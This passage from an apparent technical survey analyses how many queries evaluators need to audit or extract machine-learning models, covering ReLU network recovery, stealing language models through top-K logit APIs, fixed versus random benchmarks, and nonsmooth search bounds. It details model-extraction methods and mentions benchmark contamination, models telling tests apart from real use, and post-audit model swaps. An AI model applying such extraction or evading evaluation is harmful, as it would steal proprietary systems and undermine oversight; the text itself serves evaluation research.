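An evaluator who has recovered a model exactly needs no further queries to it. The evaluator can also compute gradients from the copy, so an outsider can run any search on the function that an insider could.

Security researchers study the same task as model extraction, or model stealing. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish three goals. A functionally equivalent copy agrees with the original on every input. A high-fidelity copy agrees on most inputs from a stated distribution, including those the original gets wrong. An accurate copy only has to perform the task about as well as the original. An evaluator looking for rare failures needs functional equivalence, because the other two goals allow the copy to differ on the inputs where the original fails.

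### A two-layer network, step by step

Milli and colleagues show how to recover the function
$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i\max(A_i\cdot x,\,0),$$
a network with $d$ inputs and one layer of $h$ ReLU units. They assume that the vectors $A_i$ have length 1 and are linearly independent, so $h$ is at most $d$. Each unit is active on one side of the hyperplane $A_i\cdot x=0$ and outputs zero on the other. The hyperplanes divide the input space into cells. Inside each cell, $f$ is linear and its gradient is the sum of $w_iA_i$ over the active units.

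The algorithm picks a random line through the input space. Along this line, the gradient stays constant until the line crosses a hyperplane, where it changes by $w_iA_i$ or $-w_iA_i$. The algorithm finds a crossing by binary search. It compares the gradient at the midpoint of a segment with the gradients at the ends, keeps a half in which the gradient changes, and repeats until the segment is so short that it almost certainly contains only one crossing. The difference between the gradients at the segment's two ends is one weighted row of the weight matrix, up to sign. After $h$ searches the algorithm has all the rows.

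The algorithm still has to determine on which side of each hyperplane the unit is active, and whether the unit adds to or subtracts from the output. Each recovered row $z$ gives two candidate units, $\max(z\cdot x,0)$ and $\max(-z\cdot x,0)$, with unknown coefficients. The values of $f$ at $h$ suitable points in one cell, and at the negatives of those points, give $2h$ linear equations for the $2h$ coefficients. The equations have a unique solution because the rows are linearly independent.

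With failure probability $\delta$, the whole procedure takes $O(h\log(h/\delta))$ queries to an oracle that returns the gradient and the value, a bound that does not depend on the input dimension $d$.

Recovery from values alone takes at least on the order of $dh$ queries. Milli and colleagues prove this by counting parameters, which works because the weights vary continuously. The class has $dh$ free parameters, and each answer gives one equation. An adversary can choose the answers so that each one reduces the dimension of the set of networks that still fit by at most one, so infinitely many networks fit after fewer than $dh$ answers. Drawing the weights from a continuous distribution extends the bound to randomised algorithms by Yao's principle.

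Milli and colleagues also adapt their algorithm to use only values, by replacing each gradient with a finite-difference estimate. The estimate is exact if all its points lie in one cell, because $f$ is linear there. The adapted algorithm uses $O(dh\log(h/\delta))$ values.

With $d=784$, the number of pixels in a small greyscale image, and $h=100$, the analysis gives about 45 halvings per search for a failure probability of 5%, if no two rows are close to parallel. That makes 4,500 gradient queries, plus 200 for the signs. The conversion needs 785 values per gradient, or about 3.5 million in all, while the lower bound is 78,400.

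Most of that gap comes from the conversion. To find a crossing, the evaluator needs only the slope along the line, which takes two values per halving. It needs the full gradient only once in each of the 101 cells the line passes through. This way, recovery takes about 88,500 values, close to the minimum. Gradients therefore reduce the number of calls by a factor of 17 to 19 in this example, well below 784.

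As in the search for failures, gradients reduce the number of calls but not the amount of information the evaluator receives. Each gradient contains 784 numbers, so 4,500 gradients contain about 3.5 million, 40 times as many as the better value-only method uses.

### Copies made by training

For other kinds of network, Milli and colleagues trained a new classifier to match either the original's outputs or both its outputs and gradients, then measured the copy's accuracy on 10,000 test images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a copy of a convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries or 1,000 output queries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same kind of network took 100 gradient queries or 10,000 output queries. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the queries needed only about tenfold. Gradients helped very little when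 the evaluator guessed the wrong architecture and used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

Gradients were more useful to an evaluator without realistic images. With random noise as input, 10 gradient queries produced a copy of the MNIST network that was 84% accurate, while 10,000 output queries produced one that was 71% accurate.

These savings are also mostly in the number of calls rather than the amount of data returned. Ten gradients of an MNIST image contain at least 7,840 numbers, and 1,000 outputs contain 10,000 if each is a list of ten class probabilities. The experiments measured accuracy, which is the easiest of the three goals. A copy that classifies 95% of ordinary digits correctly may not reproduce a particular failure of the original.

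### Counterfactuals, anchors and labels

An answer with more numbers isn't always more informative. In the audit of a linear classifier described earlier, one counterfactual explanation (the nearest input with the opposite label) was enough to show whether a feature matters. Yadav and colleagues compare this with another kind of explanation, an anchor, which is a box-shaped region around the input where the classifier gives all or nearly all points the same label.

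In the worst case, anchors give the auditor no information beyond the labels. If the classifier's boundary passes through the origin, scaling an input up or down never changes its label. An anchor whose points all lie on the ray from the origin through the queried input is therefore truthful but uninformative, and the auditor still needs on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries, as with labels alone. Typical anchors did better in experiments. On census income data, they more than halved the number of queries needed to estimate the weights equally well.

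Yadav and colleagues use random testing as a baseline. The auditor draws pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature being tested and checks whether the two labels differ. If at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of pairs get different labels, the probability that $n$ random pairs include none of these is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$, so $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ pairs are enough to find one with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\delta=5\%$ that is 300 pairs, regardless of the number of features. With a thousand features, learning the classifier from labels takes about 4,600 queries if we ignore constants, so random testing needs fewer queries. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, random testing needs 3 million pairs, while learning needs only about 14,000 queries.

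On the depth-15 decision trees described earlier, random testing took an average of 160 queries for the income data, 9 for the forest data and 905 for the credit data. The auditor who saw each input's path took an average of 10, 2 and 54, respectively.

A network is much harder to recover from labels alone, without any explanation. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) gives an attack that uses only labels and needs on the order of $d\,2^n\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries for a network with $n$ neurons. For 100 neurons, $2^n$ alone is about $10^{30}$. The query count is an upper bound from one attack, so a better label-only attack might need far fewer queries.

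### When outputs identify a network

The two-layer result depends on the network having no biases, the constants that most networks add before each ReLU. Without biases, every unit is on for half of the input space, and linear independence stops the units from cancelling one another out. With biases, three units can form a "hat", a function that rises and falls within a short interval and is zero everywhere else. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) uses hats to prove that no finite set of inputs identifies every ReLU network. For any such set, there are two different networks, each with three hidden units, that output zero on every input in it. Choosing each input based on earlier outputs doesn't help, because those outputs can all be zero.

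In practice, inputs take finitely many values, so the number of queries is finite, but it can be enormous. Jagielski and colleagues show that if each coordinate takes $p$ values, some networks with $3k$ units per layer take on the order of $p^k$ queries to extract. An image pixel has 256 levels, so with $k=10$, a network only 30 units wide can take about $10^{24}$ queries.

Most of those queries go into finding the region where the network is not zero. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) separates this search from the rest of the task for a single ReLU unit with a bias and noisy labels. Its algorithm uses about $d$ queries, up to logarithmic factors, plus those needed to find an input with a non-zero label. Once it has that input, it can collect the rest of the data nearby.

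A network whose activation functions are analytic, such as the sigmoid (an S-shaped curve), cannot contain a hat, because an analytic function that is zero throughout some region is zero everywhere. Sarangi and colleagues prove that for such a network with $q$ parameters, the outputs at almost any $2q+1$ inputs identify the function. A sigmoid network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output has 78,601 parameters, so its outputs at almost any 157,203 inputs determine its function.

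The theorem assumes exact outputs. A smooth network can approximate a hat as closely as one likes, and its outputs away from the hat are then nonzero but round to zero. The theorem guarantees that exactly one function fits the answers, but gives no practical way to find it.

An evaluator who can also see the hidden units' activations, a form of grey-box access, needs far fewer queries. Sarangi and colleagues show that for sigmoid networks, with all but a negligible set of weights, the number of queries only has to exceed the width of the widest layer, counting the input. For the network above, that means 785 queries instead of 157,203. The proof inverts the activation function, so that each layer's weights become the unknowns in a set of linear equations. Again, the reduction is in the number of calls, since the 785 queries together return 79,285 numbers, slightly more than the number of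 parameters.

For ReLU networks, the guarantee is only approximate recovery. With $L$ layers, any network that matches the original on a random sample of on the order of $Lq\log q$ outputs is close to it on average over the input distribution. If hidden activations are also available, the factor $L$ disappears. The two networks can still differ by a hat in a rarely sampled region.

Cryptographers have tried to recover deeper ReLU networks exactly. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) treats a network like a block cipher, which encrypts in rounds, and recovers it one layer at a time. Computing time was a greater obstacle to these attacks than the number of queries. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that earlier methods needed exponential time to find the signs of the neurons, and gives a polynomial-time method. *Navigating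 the Deep* (2025) still makes strict assumptions, namely a fully connected ReLU network of known architecture, an attacker who may submit any input, and raw outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic. It also aims for slightly less than exact recovery, since the copy's relative error only has to be at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

### Language models queried for probabilities

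A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Some interfaces return these probabilities, so the evaluator gets many numbers per query. Theorists have found a class of language models that an evaluator can recover efficiently with such queries.

The class consists of models with low logit rank. The definition uses a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation followed by a next token. Each entry is the logarithm of that token's probability given the beginning and continuation, shifted so that the entries for all possible next tokens average zero. The model has logit rank $r$ if every row is a weighted sum of the same $r$ rows. An evaluator who knows those rows and can compute the weights for any other beginning knows the whole model.

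In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) prove that an evaluator can learn any model whose table of log-probabilities is close to one of low rank, using a number of queries polynomial in the rank, vocabulary size and text length. For each text the evaluator submits, the oracle returns the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens. Liu and Moitra (2024) had proved a similar result in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* for models whose probabilities, rather than log-probabilities, have low rank.

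The ability to choose queries affects computing time. Even at logit rank 2, an algorithm that only reads text sampled from the model must solve a problem that researchers widely believe is intractable.

It is less certain that real language models belong to this class. The theorem requires the error of the best rank-$r$ approximation to fall as fast as $1/r^{C}$ for a large constant $C$. Golowich and colleagues measured this error on OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, and found that it fell roughly as $1/r^{0.1}$. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank about a thousand times higher. As they acknowledge, the guarantee therefore does not cover this model, although a simplified version of their algorithm did learn to produce readable sentences from a very small model trained on children's stories.

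Commercial interfaces usually return scores for only the $K$ most likely tokens. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this leaves undetermined at a single position in a text. If the scores reveal only the ratios of the returned tokens' probabilities, each hidden token may have any score up to $\tau$, the lowest revealed score. The two most different distributions that fit the answer differ in total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event, by
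$$U_K=\frac{(V-K)\,e^{\tau}}{Z+(V-K)\,e^{\tau}},$$
where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over the revealed tokens. For a small model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, $U_{20}$ averaged 0.91 out of a possible 1. If the interface returns actual probabilities, this maximum difference is the total probability of the hidden tokens, which averaged 0.18.

Hiding those probabilities did little to protect the model's abilities. Nie and colleagues trained the small model on mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%, and then tried to transfer the gain to a copy of the untrained version. Training on the top 20 scores transferred 12% of the gain, training on all the scores 56%, and training on solutions written by the model 96%. The copies trained on all the scores had closed 99% of the measured gap in output distributions, so a copy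 can match the distribution closely without acquiring all of the ability. Evaluators also should not assume that a copy that solves the same problems as the original shares its failures.

### Is black-box access white-box access with fewer queries?

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, treat black-box and white-box access as the two ends of a scale indexed by the number of queries. As that number grows without limit, the attacker learns the classifier's function exactly. A classifier's place on the scale is the number of labels an attacker needs to cause at least half as many errors, through small changes to the inputs, as an attacker who knows the function.

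Their attacker knows the task and the learning algorithm but not the training data. An attacker who also had the training data could train the same classifier without any queries, provided the algorithm was deterministic. The number of queries therefore depends on how unpredictable the classifier's decision boundary is to someone who hasn't seen the data. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, they construct a task on which the number of queries needed is at least proportional to the number of training examples, because knowing the boundary in one place helps little in predicting it elsewhere. On the same task, they expect a fixed number of queries to be enough to recover a linear classifier, since two points on its boundary determine the line.

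The scale works well for questions about the function a model computes. For ReLU networks with unrestricted inputs, though, white-box access may reveal more than any finite number of queries could, because the queries can all miss a hat function, a narrow piecewise-linear bump that is zero everywhere else.

The scale also leaves out whatever the function does not determine. Jagielski and colleagues point out that queries can at best identify the set of networks that compute the same function. Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights, as described earlier, does not change any output, nor does reordering the units or adding units that never switch on. These differences are mostly harmless, but a copy made by training can also compute the same outputs by a different mechanism. An auditor who studies the copy's mechanism may then learn nothing about the original's. Some classes of network allow fewer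 such differences. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction* cites a 1994 proof by Charles Fefferman that the outputs of a sigmoid network determine its architecture and weights, up to trivial changes such as reordering.

Even an exact copy of the function does not reveal the training history, which is not a testable property. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard even with both sets of weights, so an evaluator may be unable to confirm that a copy is exact.

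### Informative audits and secret models

Developers often have commercial reasons to keep a model secret, but answers that make a model efficient to audit also make it efficient to copy. Milli and colleagues raised this problem for saliency maps, a common form of explanation that uses gradients to show which parts of an input most affect the output. A company that offered these maps would in effect reveal its model. Averaging each gradient over several noisy versions of the input, a standard way to make the maps clearer, had almost no effect on the copies.

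The counterfactual audit of a linear classifier is an extreme case, because a single answer reveals the entire classifier to an auditor who asked about only one feature. The counterfactual lies on the classifier's boundary, and the difference between it and the queried input is perpendicular to the boundary. Together, these facts determine the whole boundary and therefore the label of every input. Yadav and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that would let the developer prove a claim about the model without revealing anything else.

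Another approach is to learn only how a model's outputs compare across groups, without reconstructing the model. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) do this to estimate the largest difference in average output between any two protected groups. The number of queries depends on the dimension $D$ of the class of possible comparisons, which measures how rich the class is, and on its star number $s$, which is roughly how many comparisons could each come out differently while the rest stay the same. To estimate the difference within a small $\varepsilon$, every auditor needs at least on the order of $\max\{D,\min\{s,1/(2\varepsilon)\}\}$ queries. Their algorithm needs at most on the order of $(D+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure.

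They also prove that choosing a limited set of such comparisons that would identify the model is NP-complete. This result offers only limited protection, because it concerns the worst-case computation needed to plan an extraction and sets no minimum on the number of queries. Their experiments are more direct evidence that the model stayed secret, since the auditor reached accurate estimates while several different models still fitted all the answers. Such an auditor has no copy of the model and must send the developer new queries to examine any other property.

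## Fixed tests and random tests

An evaluator who cannot recover a model has to choose which inputs to try. Most published benchmarks are fixed lists, so every model gets the same questions and anyone can read them beforehand. An evaluator can also draw inputs at random from a large pool and keep the draw secret until the model has answered. In the oracle model, using a fixed list corresponds to a deterministic algorithm and using a secret random draw corresponds to a randomised one. The two need very different numbers of queries for some tasks and nearly the same number for others.

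### Estimating a failure rate

Suppose a model has $N$ possible inputs, all equally likely in use, and could fail on any subset of them. The evaluator wants to know the failure rate to within 0.05.

If a model passes on every input in a fixed list of $k$, the other $N-k$ inputs could still all be passes or all be failures, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to $(N-k)/N$. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, which can be off by up to $(N-k)/(2N)$. To keep this error to at most 0.05, the list must cover at least 90% of all inputs. Choosing each input based on earlier answers does not help, because the model could pass on every input chosen, which leaves the same uncertainty about the rest.

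Now let the evaluator draw $n$ inputs independently at random and report the share that fail. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits the probability that this share $\hat p$ is far from the true rate $p$:
$$\Pr\left[\,|\hat p-p|>\varepsilon\,\right]\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$
With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the right-hand side falls to 5% at $n=\ln(40)/0.005$, or 738 draws. The number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula. With a million inputs, a fixed list needs 900,000 queries and a random draw needs 738. (Hoeffding's inequality is cautious, and the usual normal approximation gives about 385.)

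The random estimate can fail, unlike the long fixed list. Cutting the failure probability from 5% to one in a million raises the number of draws to only 2,902.

Random draws help because they make the arrangement of the failures irrelevant. If the failures were scattered at random among the inputs, the first 738 entries of any fixed list would work as well as 738 random draws. Yao's principle likewise exchanges randomness in the algorithm for randomness in the function.

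### When a fixed list is as good as a random one

The lower bound for fixed lists concerns the worst model for a given list. A developer who has the list can produce such a model by training on its questions, and may do so by accident if the training data includes a website that contains the list. The comparison between published lists and deterministic algorithms exaggerates the danger when the developer has never seen the list, because the bad model still exists in the class but nobody has a way to pick it out.

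Hoeffding's inequality requires the model to be independent of the draw. A secret list therefore gives the full guarantee on its first use, provided the evaluator drew its entries at random from the right distribution. A published list drawn the same way gives the same guarantee for a model whose weights were final before the list came out. A secret list that experts wrote by hand gives no such guarantee, because the failure rate on it need not be close to the failure rate in use. A random draw becomes a fixed list if the evaluator announces the seed of the random-number generator in advance.

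Reusing a secret list weakens the guarantee. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models on the same random list, and all were finished before any score came out. The chance that at least one estimate is off by more than 0.05 is at most 100 times the chance for a single model, so 1,659 draws are enough. If developers see each score and adjust the next version, the later versions depend on the list, and the calculation no longer applies. Drawing a new list for each version avoids the problem. All of this assumes that the model cannot distinguish test inputs from ordinary ones.

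### Averages of smooth scores

The 90% requirement came from allowing any pattern of failures. But an evaluator may know something about the pattern, for example that similar inputs get similar scores. Estimating the average score is then a problem in numerical integration, and the classical result is a theorem Nikolai Bakhvalov published in 1959.

Bakhvalov considered functions on the $d$-dimensional unit cube whose partial derivatives up to order $r$ are bounded. The smallest worst-case error in estimating a function's average from $n$ of its values is of order $n^{-r/d}$ for deterministic methods and $n^{-r/d-1/2}$ for randomised ones. With $r=1$ and ignoring constants, an error of 0.05 in one dimension takes about 20 values with a deterministic method and 7 with a randomised one. In ten dimensions, it takes about ten trillion values with a deterministic method and 150 with a randomised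 one.

The deterministic lower bound uses the adversary from the minimisation problem on the cube. The adversary divides the cube into $2n$ equal cells and answers 0 to each of $n$ queries. At least half the cells then contain no query point, and the function may have a bump in each of them. The cells have sides of order $n^{-1/d}$, so the limit on the derivatives allows bumps with heights of order $n^{-r/d}$. The bumps can all point up or all point down, which raises or lowers the average by an amount of the same order.

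The best randomised method combines a fixed test with a random one. It spends half its queries on a regular grid and fits an approximation $g$ to the results. The average of $g$, which takes no further queries to compute, is the first estimate. The method then spends the other half of its queries at random points and corrects the estimate by adding the average of $f-g$ at those points. Since $f-g$ is at most of order $n^{-r/d}$, the sampling error is smaller than this bound by a factor of about $\sqrt n$. An evaluator could do the same by training a predictor of the model's scores on a fixed benchmark, then correcting the predictor's average with a random sample. A bad predictor makes the correction noisier but does not bias it.

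The constants in Bakhvalov's theorem depend on $d$, so the theorem does not show how the number of queries grows with dimension at a fixed accuracy. *The Exponential Price of Determinism in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Kornowski, 2026) cites a 2014 result by Aicke Hinrichs and colleagues that, for functions with values between $-1$ and 1 and slope at most 1, deterministic integration to some fixed accuracy requires exponentially many function values in $d$. But the average of the function's values at $n$ random points has a root-mean-square error of at most $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension, so 400 values are enough to bring this error down to 0.05.

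Random choices can also help where simple sampling fails. Suppose the failures fill a convex region that may be a tiny fraction of the input space, and the evaluator can only check whether a given input lies in it. Kornowski notes that deterministic algorithms need exponentially many such checks to estimate the region's volume to a fixed accuracy, while randomised algorithms need a number polynomial in $d$. The randomised algorithms, by Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan, take a random walk inside the region, so the evaluator must already have found a failure to start from.

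### A stopping rule for functions with kinks

Randomness is less obviously useful in a search. On a smooth function, deterministic gradient ascent reaches a nearly flat point in a number of steps that does not depend on the dimension. But the score computed by a ReLU network has kinks, where this analysis does not apply.

Suppose the evaluator knows only that the slope of the score never exceeds $L$. (In the earlier bounds for smooth functions, $L$ limited how fast the gradient changes.) The score $1-|x|$, for example, peaks at 0, but its slope is $1$ or $-1$ everywhere else, so a search that stops only when the gradient is small will not stop unless it lands exactly on the peak. Ding and Yuan (2026), in *Exponential Deterministic Query Complexity of Goldstein Stationarity*, point out that for such functions, a small gradient at the reported point itself can be impossible to guarantee with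 any finite number of queries.

Goldstein stationarity, mentioned earlier, is a weaker goal that goes back to a 1977 paper by A. A. Goldstein. It requires some weighted average of the gradients within distance $\delta$ of $x$ to have length at most $\varepsilon$. The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, and at a kink the limits of nearby gradients count as gradients. For $1-|x|$, every point within $\delta$ of the peak qualifies, because slopes of $1$ and $-1$ both occur nearby and average to zero. Points farther away do not, because all the slopes near them are the same.

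If a point $x$ does not qualify, the evaluator can still raise the score. Let $g$ be the shortest weighted average of the gradients within $\delta$ of $x$. Its length is more than $\varepsilon$, and each of those gradients has a component of more than $\varepsilon$ in the direction of $g$. A step of length $\delta$ in that direction therefore raises the score by more than $\delta\varepsilon$. If the score can rise by at most $\Delta$ in total, the evaluator can take at most $\Delta/(\delta\varepsilon)$ such steps.

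The difficulty is finding the direction, since $g$ depends on gradients throughout the neighbourhood and each query returns the gradient at only one point. Randomised methods build it up gradually:

1. Start with the gradient at $x$ as a first guess $g$.
2. Try a step of length $\delta$ in the direction of $g$. If the score rises by at least half of $\delta\|g\|$, accept the step and start again from the new point.
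3. Otherwise, the average slope along the step was less than half of $\|g\|$. Query the gradient at a random point on the segment just tried. On average, its component along $g$ is also less than half of $\|g\|$, so mixing some of it into $g$ gives a shorter weighted average.
4. Stop if $g$ is now no longer than $\varepsilon$, because $x$ then qualifies. Otherwise try again with the new $g$.

Shortening $g$ from at most $L$ to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $L^2/\varepsilon^2$ gradients. There are on the order of $\Delta/\delta\varepsilon$ accepted steps, so the total is of order $\Delta L^2/\delta\varepsilon^3$, which doesn't depend on the dimension. For fixed $L$ and $\Delta$, this is the rate of $1/\delta\varepsilon^3$ that Ding and Yuan quote for randomised methods, up to logarithmic factors. *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026)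 gives a matching lower bound for methods that explore a coordinate only after it has appeared in an observed gradient.

### The same search without random choices

A deterministic algorithm chooses the point on the segment by a rule, and an adversary who knows the rule can put the low slopes everywhere else. Until 2026, the best lower bounds for deterministic algorithms grew only in proportion to $d$. Michael Jordan and colleagues, who proved one of these bounds in 2023, asked whether some deterministic method might need only a number of queries polynomial in $d$, $1/\delta$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

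Ding and Yuan, and independently Kornowski, showed that none can. In Ding and Yuan's version, every deterministic algorithm needs at least
$$\left\lfloor\left(\frac{L-\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-2)/2}\right\rfloor$$
queries on some function, provided that $d\ge3$, $\varepsilon<L/3$ and $\delta<\Delta/L$. The bound holds even with a local oracle. For $L=\Delta=1$, $\delta=1/2$ and $\varepsilon=1/8$, it is $3.5^{(d-2)/2}$ rounded down, or about $4.6\times10^{26}$ queries with 100 input coordinates. The randomised rate $1/(\delta\varepsilon^3)$ is 1,024 for the same accuracy, before constants and logarithmic factors.

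The proof uses a resisting oracle that answers every query the same way. It reports that the value is 0 and that the function near the queried point is a plane with a fixed slope. The answer is the same even after the algorithm steps uphill, so the function has to drop back to 0 between the two points. The proof must then exhibit a function that fits all these answers and has no Goldstein stationary point among the queried inputs or the returned one.

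Earlier proofs relied on a direction perpendicular to all the queried points, which need not exist once there are $d$ of them. The new proofs require only a direction $w$ that is not nearly parallel to the line joining any two queried points. For small $\varepsilon$, each pair of points rules out a fraction of directions that shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^d$. There are about $T^2/2$ pairs after $T$ queries, so a suitable $w$ remains until $T$ is around $(1/\varepsilon)^{d/2}$. The adversary can then join the small planes so that every gradient near a queried point has a component of more than $\varepsilon$ along $w$, so no weighted average of those gradients can be shorter than $\varepsilon$.

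Kornowski obtains the bound $(L/32\varepsilon)^{d/2}$ for $\varepsilon<L/32$, a narrower range of accuracies. The same paper shows that the bound still holds when the function's kinks are slightly rounded off so that its gradient is continuous. It also shows that a deterministic algorithm may make exponentially many queries without finding a higher value than the one it started with, because all the queried points have the same value.

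The inputs in these theorems can be any lists of numbers, but the pixels of an image must stay within a fixed range. Ding and Yuan (2026), in *Deterministic Oracle Complexity for Goldstein Stationarity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Constraints*, show that deterministic algorithms still need exponentially many queries when inputs are restricted to boxes or balls and $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are small enough. The restriction could have made the problem easier, because a search can then end at the edge of the permitted region even if the score is still rising there.

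### Randomness compared with gradients

An evaluator with black-box access can also use random choices. *An Algorithm with Optimal Dimension-Dependence for Zero-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* (Kornowski and Shamir, 2023) gives a method that finds a Goldstein stationary point of a function $f$ using only function values, on the order of $d/\delta\varepsilon^3$ of them. The method works on a blurred version of $f$, whose value at $x$ is the average of $f$ over a small ball around $x$. Two values of $f$, on opposite sides of a point, give an unbiased estimate of the blurred function's gradient at that point. The values may be noisy if the noise is the same for both values in a pair.

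Earlier methods of this kind needed $d^{3/2}$ in place of $d$, and the researchers who developed them had suggested that this might be unavoidable. Blurring removes the kinks, but in high dimensions the blurred function still curves sharply, so those methods had to take small steps. Kornowski and Shamir avoid the extra factor by looking for a Goldstein stationary point of the blurred function, which depends on its slope and not on its curvature. They prove that any such point is also Goldstein stationary for the original function, with a slightly larger $\delta$. If an evaluator sends the queries in batches of about $d$, the number of batches does not depend on the dimension.

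Deterministic methods can also work from values alone. Ding and Yuan describe one that tries a step in each direction from a fixed set, which has to be exponentially large to include a direction close enough to the right one. The table compares the four cases, with numbers for $d=100$, $L=\Delta=1$, $\delta=1/2$ and $\varepsilon=1/8$.

| | Values only | Values and gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Exponential in $d$; at least $4.6\times10^{26}$ | Exponential in $d$; at least $4.6\times10^{26}$ |
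| Randomised | Order $d/\delta\varepsilon^3$; 102,400 times a constant | Order $1/\delta\varepsilon^3$, up to logarithms; 1,024 times a constant |

On this task, choosing queries at random helps far more than having gradients. Gradients reduce the number of queries a randomised evaluator needs by a factor of about $d$, but the number a deterministic evaluator needs still grows exponentially. A black-box evaluator that sees only scores but chooses its queries at random has a better guarantee than a white-box evaluator that follows a fixed procedure with access to every derivative.

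The comparison depends on the accuracy $\varepsilon$. Ding and Yuan also prove that if $\varepsilon$ lies between $L/\sqrt2$ and $L$, a deterministic method that uses values and gradients needs at most $2+\Delta L/\bigl(\delta(2\varepsilon^2-L^2)\bigr)$ queries in any dimension. With $\varepsilon=0.8$ and the other numbers as in the table, this bound is 9 queries. Meeting such a loose requirement is weak evidence that the search has made progress, since every point meets it once $\varepsilon$ reaches $L$. For $\varepsilon$ between $L/3$ and $L/\sqrt2$, nobody knows how the number of queries depends on the dimension.

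It also depends on what the algorithm knows about the function. If the gradient changes at a limited rate, even a very high one, a deterministic method by Jordan and colleagues needs only about $1/\delta\varepsilon^3$ queries times the logarithm of that rate. Smoothing the function first could let a deterministic evaluator use this method, but Kornowski proves that doing so through an oracle, while preserving the stationary points, takes exponentially many queries. This bound does not apply to an auditor with white-box access to a ReLU network, because Jordan and colleagues also showed how to smooth such a network deterministically by using its architecture.

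The adversary builds the hard function around one particular algorithm, which a developer who does not know the evaluator's algorithm cannot do. So even for a black-box evaluator, the bound does not mean that deterministic attacks on real networks usually fail. A search that takes its random numbers from a generator with a fixed seed is also deterministic, so some function defeats it. As with secret test lists, the evaluator is protected because the model does not depend on the seed.

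### Gradients without values

Random choices can also make up for missing information. Some tools, such as saliency maps, show an evaluator the gradient of a score without the score itself. In *On the complexity of finding stationary points of smooth functions*, Chewi, Bubeck and Salim (2022) work out how this affects the number of queries needed to find a point where the slope of a smooth function of one variable is less than $\varepsilon$. They scale the problem so that the slope changes at a rate of at most 1 and the score can rise by at most 1 from its starting value. The table gives the order of the number of queries and its value at $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants.

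| | Gradient only | Gradient and value |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | $1/\varepsilon^2$ (10,000) | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ (about 5) |
| Randomised | $1/\varepsilon$ (100) | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ (about 5) |

All four rates are the best possible up to constants. To see where they come from, suppose every query returns a slope of exactly $\varepsilon$. A score that kept rising at that rate would rise by 1, the most allowed, within a distance of $1/\varepsilon$, so it must fall somewhere in between, and its slope is zero where it turns.

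An adversary can hide the falls between a deterministic algorithm's queries. In a gap of length $\ell$, the slope can dip and recover, which lowers the score by $\ell^2/4$ compared with a steady rise. With $N$ evenly spaced queries, the gaps have length $1/(\varepsilon N)$, and together they can lower the score by $1/(4\varepsilon^2 N)$. This is enough to cancel the whole rise if $N$ is at most $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$.

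Against a randomised algorithm, the adversary must place the falls in advance. Its best choice is essentially a single fall of length about 1, somewhere in a stretch of length $1/\varepsilon$. A random query lands in the fall with probability about $\varepsilon$, so about $1/\varepsilon$ queries are enough to find it.

If the oracle also returns the value, the evaluator can use binary search. If the value at a point is lower than a steady rise would give, the score has already fallen somewhere to the left. Each query then roughly halves the interval to search, so randomness no longer helps. Values alone are enough, since two nearby values give the slope. In one dimension, an interface that returns only scores is therefore far more useful than one that returns only gradients. Lacking values is an even greater handicap for functions with kinks. Ding and Yuan cite a proof by Jordan and colleagues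 that, without values, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee finding a Goldstein stationary point in any finite number of gradient queries.

Chewi and colleagues conjectured that randomness would stop helping gradient-only searches of smooth functions in two dimensions. Zhou and colleagues refuted this with a randomised method that needs about $1/\varepsilon^{4/3}$ gradients, up to logarithmic factors, while deterministic methods still need $1/\varepsilon^2$. If the search can also use values in two dimensions, randomness saves at most a logarithmic factor over Hollender and Zampetakis's deterministic method, which needs $1/\varepsilon$ queries. For smooth functions in high dimensions, the lower bounds of Carmon and colleagues show that randomness saves at most a constant factor over gradient ascent. An evaluator who has both values and gradients of a smooth score therefore gains little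 from a randomised search.

### Owners who change the model after the audit

Random draws have an advantage in estimating a failure rate only if the model is fixed before the draw. A company could pass an audit and then replace the model. If the auditor can repeat old queries, the new model has to give the same answers to those, but it can behave differently on all other inputs.

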